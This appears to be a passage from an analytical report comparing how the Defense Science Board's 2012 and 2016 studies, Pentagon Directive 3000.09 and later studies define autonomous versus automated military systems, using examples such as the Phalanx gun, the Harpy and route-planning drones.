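The 2012 rule gives the same answer every time, and the other two explanations in the 2012 report lead to much the same result. The 2016 definition separates the systems. The governor and the homing drone are clearly not autonomous under it, because neither has any alternatives to consider. This is a practical advantage over the 2012 rule, since it gives a buyer grounds to reject an "autonomous" aircraft that only follows fixed routines. The working definition on page 99 is less useful here because it excludes the governor only for being made of metal and not software. That reason would no longer apply if an engineer replaced the spinning weights with a chip that did the same calculation.

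The route planner seems to be just the kind of system the 2016 study meant by "autonomous," but it also runs on fixed rules. A typical planner starts from the drone's position and extends possible routes one leg at a time. It adds up the fuel and danger of each, sets aside those with high totals, and stops when it has found the route home with the lowest total. Its programmers prescribed every step, so it produces the same route whenever it gets the same map. The planner is automated if described by its steps, which permit no deviations, but it composes and selects if described by its routes, because no programmer wrote them down and it will change them if a new radar appears.

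The sensible reading is that an autonomous system can deviate from any particular course of action, but not from its own code. On this reading, the planner is autonomous and the homing drone isn't. If a system had to deviate from its code to be autonomous, no ordinary computer would qualify unless it malfunctioned, and the 2016 group would have had no autonomous systems to study. The group also wrote that autonomous functions reside in software "replete with branching logic", which fairly describes a large number of rules.

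A drawback of that reading is that it makes the line a matter of degree. A planner builds its routes out of pieces that its programmers supplied, such as legs between points on a grid. The pieces supplied to a drone with three stored routes are whole routes, and it has almost no freedom to combine them. With ten thousand stored routes, it might behave just like the planner, although it would never compose a route. A drone that tossed a coin to choose between two stored routes would be less predictable but no more autonomous.

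The classifier is harder to categorize. It isn't governed by prescriptive rules in the usual sense, because nobody gave it a rule such as "if the shadow is longer than two meters, report a mine". It learned to tell mines from rocks through training that adjusted millions of numbers. But it doesn't compose courses of action either, since it only assigns one of two labels that its designers chose. It therefore fails the test for autonomy without clearly meeting the description of automation. One could call it automated because it does the same arithmetic on every picture once training is over, but that argument applies equally to the route planner.

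The gap exists because one sentence describes systems that follow rigid rules, the other states what an autonomous system must be able to do, and a machine may fit neither. The best defense of the definition is the group's remark that autonomy belongs to systems rather than components. A classifier is usually a component. In the group's recommended mine-clearing project, the classifier would operate inside an underwater vehicle, pick out objects that looked like mines, and send them to a distant operator for confirmation. The question would then be whether the vehicle as a whole, rather than the classifier, could compose a search and change it.

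Appealing to the larger machine works for the underwater vehicle but not for every classifier. The Defense Science Board's group listed Google's password classifiers among its commercial examples of autonomous sensing and decision support. These use signals such as location and time of day to judge whether a person logging in is the account's owner. The larger system does little more than let the person in or refuse them based on that judgment.

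## How the Pentagon and researchers used the two definitions

In November 2012, four months after the Defense Science Board forwarded its task force's report, the Pentagon issued a policy that used "autonomous" differently. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), better known as Directive 3000.09, covers only weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human ...". A weapon is semi-autonomous if its designers intend it to engage only targets that an operator has selected.

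Unlike a DSB report, a directive binds the department. This one lists eight other policies as references but no DSB report. The drafters limited its definitions to the purposes of the directive, so they were not trying to define the word for other uses.

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems," never defines autonomy. It says that semi-autonomous weapons may "employ autonomy" to track targets, rank them or home in on them, so a weapon can have a good deal of autonomy without being classed as autonomous. That makes sense under the 2012 task force's rule that any capability delegated to a machine is autonomous, but nothing in the directive connects it to that rule.

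### A gun that fires by itself

The Phalanx gun on US Navy ships shows how much the directive differs from the DSB's 2016 definition. Its radar finds an incoming missile, and the gun then tracks it, aims and fires, because the crew may have only seconds to react. *AI, Robots, and Swarms* (Ilachinski 2017), a study for the Navy's research organization CNA, listed the Phalanx among weapons with a person "on the loop", meaning that the crew can stop it but doesn't have to approve each engagement. At least thirty countries had similar supervised defensive weapons and had used them only against objects such as missiles and aircraft.

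Under the directive, the gun is an autonomous weapon because it selects its targets and fires without further help. The crew can stop it, but the definition explicitly includes weapons that operators can override. Under the 2016 definition, the gun is automated because it has only one course of action, shooting at whatever meets its criteria, and fixed rules determine when it shoots.

The gun doesn't compare several ways of dealing with a missile, such as jamming it or turning the ship. It does calculate a new aim for every missile, much as a route planner works out a new route, but if that counted as composing, the steam governor would also qualify, since it finds a new valve position for every change of speed.

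Much of the difference comes from the word "select", which refers to targets in the directive and to courses of action in the 2016 definition. Two more weapons illustrate this. The first is the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that flies a search pattern over an area and dives into any enemy radar it finds. The second is a hypothetical missile that plans its own route around enemy defenses to a target an operator has chosen.

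| Weapon | Directive 3000.09 | 2016 definition, page 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx gun, firing by itself | Autonomous, with human supervision | Automated |
| Harpy | Autonomous | Probably automated, since it follows a search pattern and programmed criteria |
| Route-planning missile | Semi-autonomous | Autonomous in its navigation |

Ilachinski called the Harpy the only weapon in service that operated without human supervision, though he also listed it among supervised weapons. If the first description is right, the weapon under the least human control does not meet the 2016 definition of autonomy, while the missile under closer control does. That would be a strange result for a policy meant to prevent attacks on the wrong target, because whether a person chose the target matters more for that purpose than how sophisticated the missile's navigation is.

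How closely the Pentagon examines a weapon depends on its use as well as its label. Under the 2012 directive, two under secretaries and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had to approve certain weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The Department of Defense exempted supervised autonomous weapons that defend a crewed ship or base against sudden or overwhelming attacks, as long as they do not select people as targets. A Phalanx gun qualified for the exemption on a destroyer but not on a ship without a crew.

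The directive requires senior approval for lethal fully autonomous weapons, and it lets the deputy secretary waive most of the review when a military need is urgent. Its text doesn't support Ilachinski's statement that it prohibits these weapons.

### Research offices and the Joint Staff, 2013 to 2016

The Multinational Capability Development Campaign (MCDC), a group of mostly allied countries, contrasted autonomy with automatic functioning in policy guidance from 2013 and 2014, before the DSB separated autonomy from fixed rules in 2016. According to MCDC's *Autonomy in Defence Systems*, automatic functioning requires fixed inputs, fixed rules and defined outputs. The 2016 study's sentence about "prescriptive rules" is similar, but the similarity does not show that the DSB took the idea from MCDC.

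The Pentagon's research managers, by contrast, took their definition from the 2012 report. Jon Bornstein led the Autonomy Community of Interest, which coordinated autonomy research across the services and had a portfolio of $149 million in the 2015 budget. In *DoD Autonomy Roadmap*, a March 2015 briefing for industry, Bornstein (2015) put the 2012 report on the first slide after the outline. He used the executive summary's sentence about "automatic" or "self-governing" actions and left out chapter 3's definition in terms of the human-machine system.

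Bornstein also changed the task force's "programmed" boundaries to "specified" ones on his slide. The change may have been accidental, but it is arguably an improvement, because an officer can specify a boundary, such as the edge of a search area, without programming anything.

The same slide recommends the task force's framework of echelons, timelines and trade-offs but does not mention its advice to abandon levels of autonomy. The slide ends with the statement that neither the soldier nor the machine "is truly autonomous". Later in the briefing, Bornstein described the test of a "fully autonomous system" as a distant goal, which is hard to reconcile with that statement.

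The broad definition suited a research portfolio because it let the managers include very different work. Bornstein listed the "automation of low-level behaviors" as a near-term trend under machine perception and reasoning, and he counted the F-16's automatic ground-avoidance system as "fielded autonomy" under trust. That system would be hard to call autonomous under the 2016 definition, since it performs one prescribed maneuver when a crash is imminent. But studying whether pilots trust it is useful whether or not it counts as autonomous.

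Meanwhile, the Joint Staff, which supports the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, was writing a concept for how the services would use robots together. Lutz (2016), in *Robotic and Autonomous Systems (RAS) and the Joint Force*, described the concept's central idea as mixed teams of people and robotic systems by 2035. The finished concept is dated October 19, 2016, according to a footnote in the Australian Defence Force's *Concept for Robotic and Autonomous Systems* (2021). That was four months after the Defense Science Board forwarded its *Summer Study on Autonomy*.

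Nevertheless, the Joint Staff did not separate automated systems from autonomous ones, unlike the DSB's 2016 group. *Autonomy Strategy and Roadmap* (Olson, 2019), a set of slides by a civilian Navy official, reproduced the Joint Staff's definition of autonomy as the amount of independence that people grant a system for a given task, and as "a spectrum of automation". Under this definition, commanders can adjust the system's independent decision making to suit the mission, the risk and the degree of teamwork between people and machines.

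On this view, it makes little sense to ask whether the Phalanx is automated or autonomous. A captain who lets it fire by itself grants it more independence for that one task than a captain who requires approval for each shot. This view is closer to the 2012 report, which described autonomy as a continuum and based its working rule on delegation, than to the 2016 study. But Olson credited the definition to the Joint Staff, not to either DSB report. Some of its wording is closer to the 2004 NIST definitions, including the dictionary phrase about the "condition or quality of being self-governing". The writers may have used NIST's publication or the same dictionary.

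### Ilachinski's study for the Navy

Ilachinski's January 2017 study was the most detailed early reading of the DSB's 2016 definition. His main complaint was that engineers, program managers and AI researchers had no common language. He collected definitions from fourteen sources, including both DSB reports and Directive 3000.09, and listed nineteen kinds of autonomy from the research literature, from "adjustable autonomy" to "belief autonomy". At the time, the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms had no entry for "autonomy" or "autonomous systems".

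His definition used the compose-and-select wording almost exactly as it appears in the 2016 study, but in his list of terms he cited three robotics books, one of them by Robin Murphy of the 2012 task force. In a later chapter he credited a paraphrase of the definition to the 2016 study and complained that this "otherwise laudably comprehensive" report gave only a "cursory" definition. He also cited Lawrence Shattuck's 2015 NASA slides, the source in the DSB's footnote, but for a different point. He could have taken the wording from either the study or the slides.

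Ilachinski then made the test stricter. He required an autonomous system to be able to respond to situations that nobody had programmed it for or anticipated before deployment, and to adapt by learning without human supervision. The 2016 group had not required learning. A route planner that finds a new way home when a radar appears would pass the 2016 test, but it would fail Ilachinski's if it never learns.

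Hardly any machine of the time would have met the stricter definition of autonomy. Ilachinski wrote of what would happen "if and when" autonomous systems "finally arrive". Seven months earlier, the chairs of the 2016 study had used "autonomous" more loosely and described autonomous capabilities as already widespread.

Ilachinski also used the word loosely. Directly below his definition, he adopted the directive's three classes of weapon, under which the Phalanx is a "supervised autonomous" system already in service. Elsewhere he wrote that people usually define automated systems as rule-based, and he put self-driving cars and many military weapons in that group. He explained that a machine can operate without human help and still be quite simple, so some people call it autonomous and others automated.

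His stricter definition also makes it harder to satisfy the Department of Defense directive, which required testers to show that autonomous weapons "function as anticipated" in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. Testing a Phalanx this way is already difficult. If an autonomous system must be able to deal with the unforeseen, testers have to predict how it will behave in situations they haven't thought of. Ilachinski argued that existing tests, which mostly took place in closed, scripted settings, could not do this because the machine and its surroundings had too many possible states to search. He added that a system that learns would need new tests and certification throughout its life, since its behavior may change after it passes.

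Ilachinski was more sympathetic to the 2012 report. He accepted its case against levels of autonomy, on the grounds that a single scale ignores the context of a mission, but found that no usable framework had replaced them in the four and a half years since. He called the task force's proposal a "skeleton" and recommended developing it together with the lessons of ALFUS, NIST's stalled project to rate unmanned systems. The combination is slightly awkward, because the task force wanted to end efforts like ALFUS. But ALFUS did measure the difficulty of the mission and the environment, which are part of the context that Ilachinski thought other scales left out.

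Ilachinski also criticized how the 2016 study defined trust. The study group had warned that people might trust autonomous systems too much or too little, but he thought its definition of trust was "tepid" and wrote that it gave little guidance on how to apply the idea.

### Levels and automation in later plans

The services' plans continued to mix the vocabularies. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap* (2017), which looks ahead to 2042, has separate chapters on autonomy and human-machine collaboration, although the 2012 task force had argued against treating them as separate subjects. C4ISRNET's *New military drone roadmap ambivalent on killer robots* (2018) quoted the roadmap's description of an armed robotic "wingman" that could do most of the work of identifying and tracking targets and deciding which threats matter most, while a person would still decide whether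 to fire. The planners hoped to have such a machine between 2029 and 2042.

They called this a "level of automation", although the wingman would be far more capable than the Phalanx, which the directive classes as autonomous. The term makes some sense because, under the directive, the wingman would be semi-autonomous as long as an operator selected each target, however sophisticated its software was.

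Olson's 2019 slides for the Navy show how much of the older thinking had survived. One chart has four steps under the heading of increasing autonomy:

- A pilot flies one aircraft directly.
- A pilot plots routes on a map for several aircraft of different types.
- A supervisor oversees about twelve aircraft, on the model of an air traffic controller.
- An "executive" gives orders such as "follow that ship", and software generates the routes.

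Olson's chart is a scale of levels, and the 2012 task force had advised the Pentagon seven years earlier to give up such levels. Its third step also depends on the comparison with air traffic control that Murphy had criticized in 2015. In Olson's defense, the chart describes how people give orders to aircraft. That is closer to the original purpose of Sheridan and Verplank's scale than rating the aircraft would be.

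Olson also used "autonomy at rest", the 2016 study's term for autonomous software with no physical body, without citing the study. Directly below the Joint Staff's definition of autonomy as a spectrum of automation, he wrote that autonomy is "more than automation" because it involves making intelligent choices in a changing environment. The two statements are compatible if only the upper part of the spectrum involves such choices, but then someone has to decide where that part begins, as the 2016 group had tried to do.

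### The 2023 directive

The Pentagon did not adopt the 2016 distinction when it revised its weapons policy in January 2023. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) kept the old definition almost unchanged, replacing "human operator" with "operator". The directive still defines an operator as a person, so the change made little practical difference. Its references again include no DSB report.

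The 2012 directive applied to guided munitions that can "independently select and discriminate targets". In 2023 the drafters changed this to munitions "capable of automated target selection". The 2016 group had used "independently" to define autonomous systems and "automated" for systems that fall short of autonomy. The 2023 directive treats automated target selection as something that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons do, so its drafters evidently did not use the words in the 2016 sense.

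The new glossary makes the line between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons clearer. Under both versions, an operator can select a "specific target group" instead of a single target. In the new glossary, this means a particular formation of tanks, for example, and not a type of tank. Someone who launches a Harpy against enemy radars in general has therefore not selected its targets, so the Harpy counts as autonomous.

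The Department of Defense also widened the exemption from senior review. A supervised weapon no longer needs that review to defend a deployed vessel that has no crew, provided it engages only objects, not people. For example, a Phalanx on a crewless ship needed senior approval under the 2012 rules but no longer does. The gun works as it did before, and it still counts as autonomous under the definition.

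In *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, a Pentagon news story (Garamone, 2023), an official described the revision as "a clarification, not a major change" and said that not all autonomous weapons would use AI. The second point follows from the directive, since a gun with a radar and a few fixed rules can select and engage targets. It contradicts Ilachinski, who had concluded from his version of the compose-and-select test that autonomous systems are "inherently, and irreducibly, artificially intelligent robots".

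Participants in the international debate on autonomous weapons also widely used the directive's 2012 definition, according to *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, an article from a Brazilian institute for international relations. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reported that they still had no agreed definition of their own in March 2026. It dated the directive's latest update to January 2023 and explained that the Pentagon's categories depend mainly on the operator's role in choosing and engaging targets, not on how advanced the weapon is.
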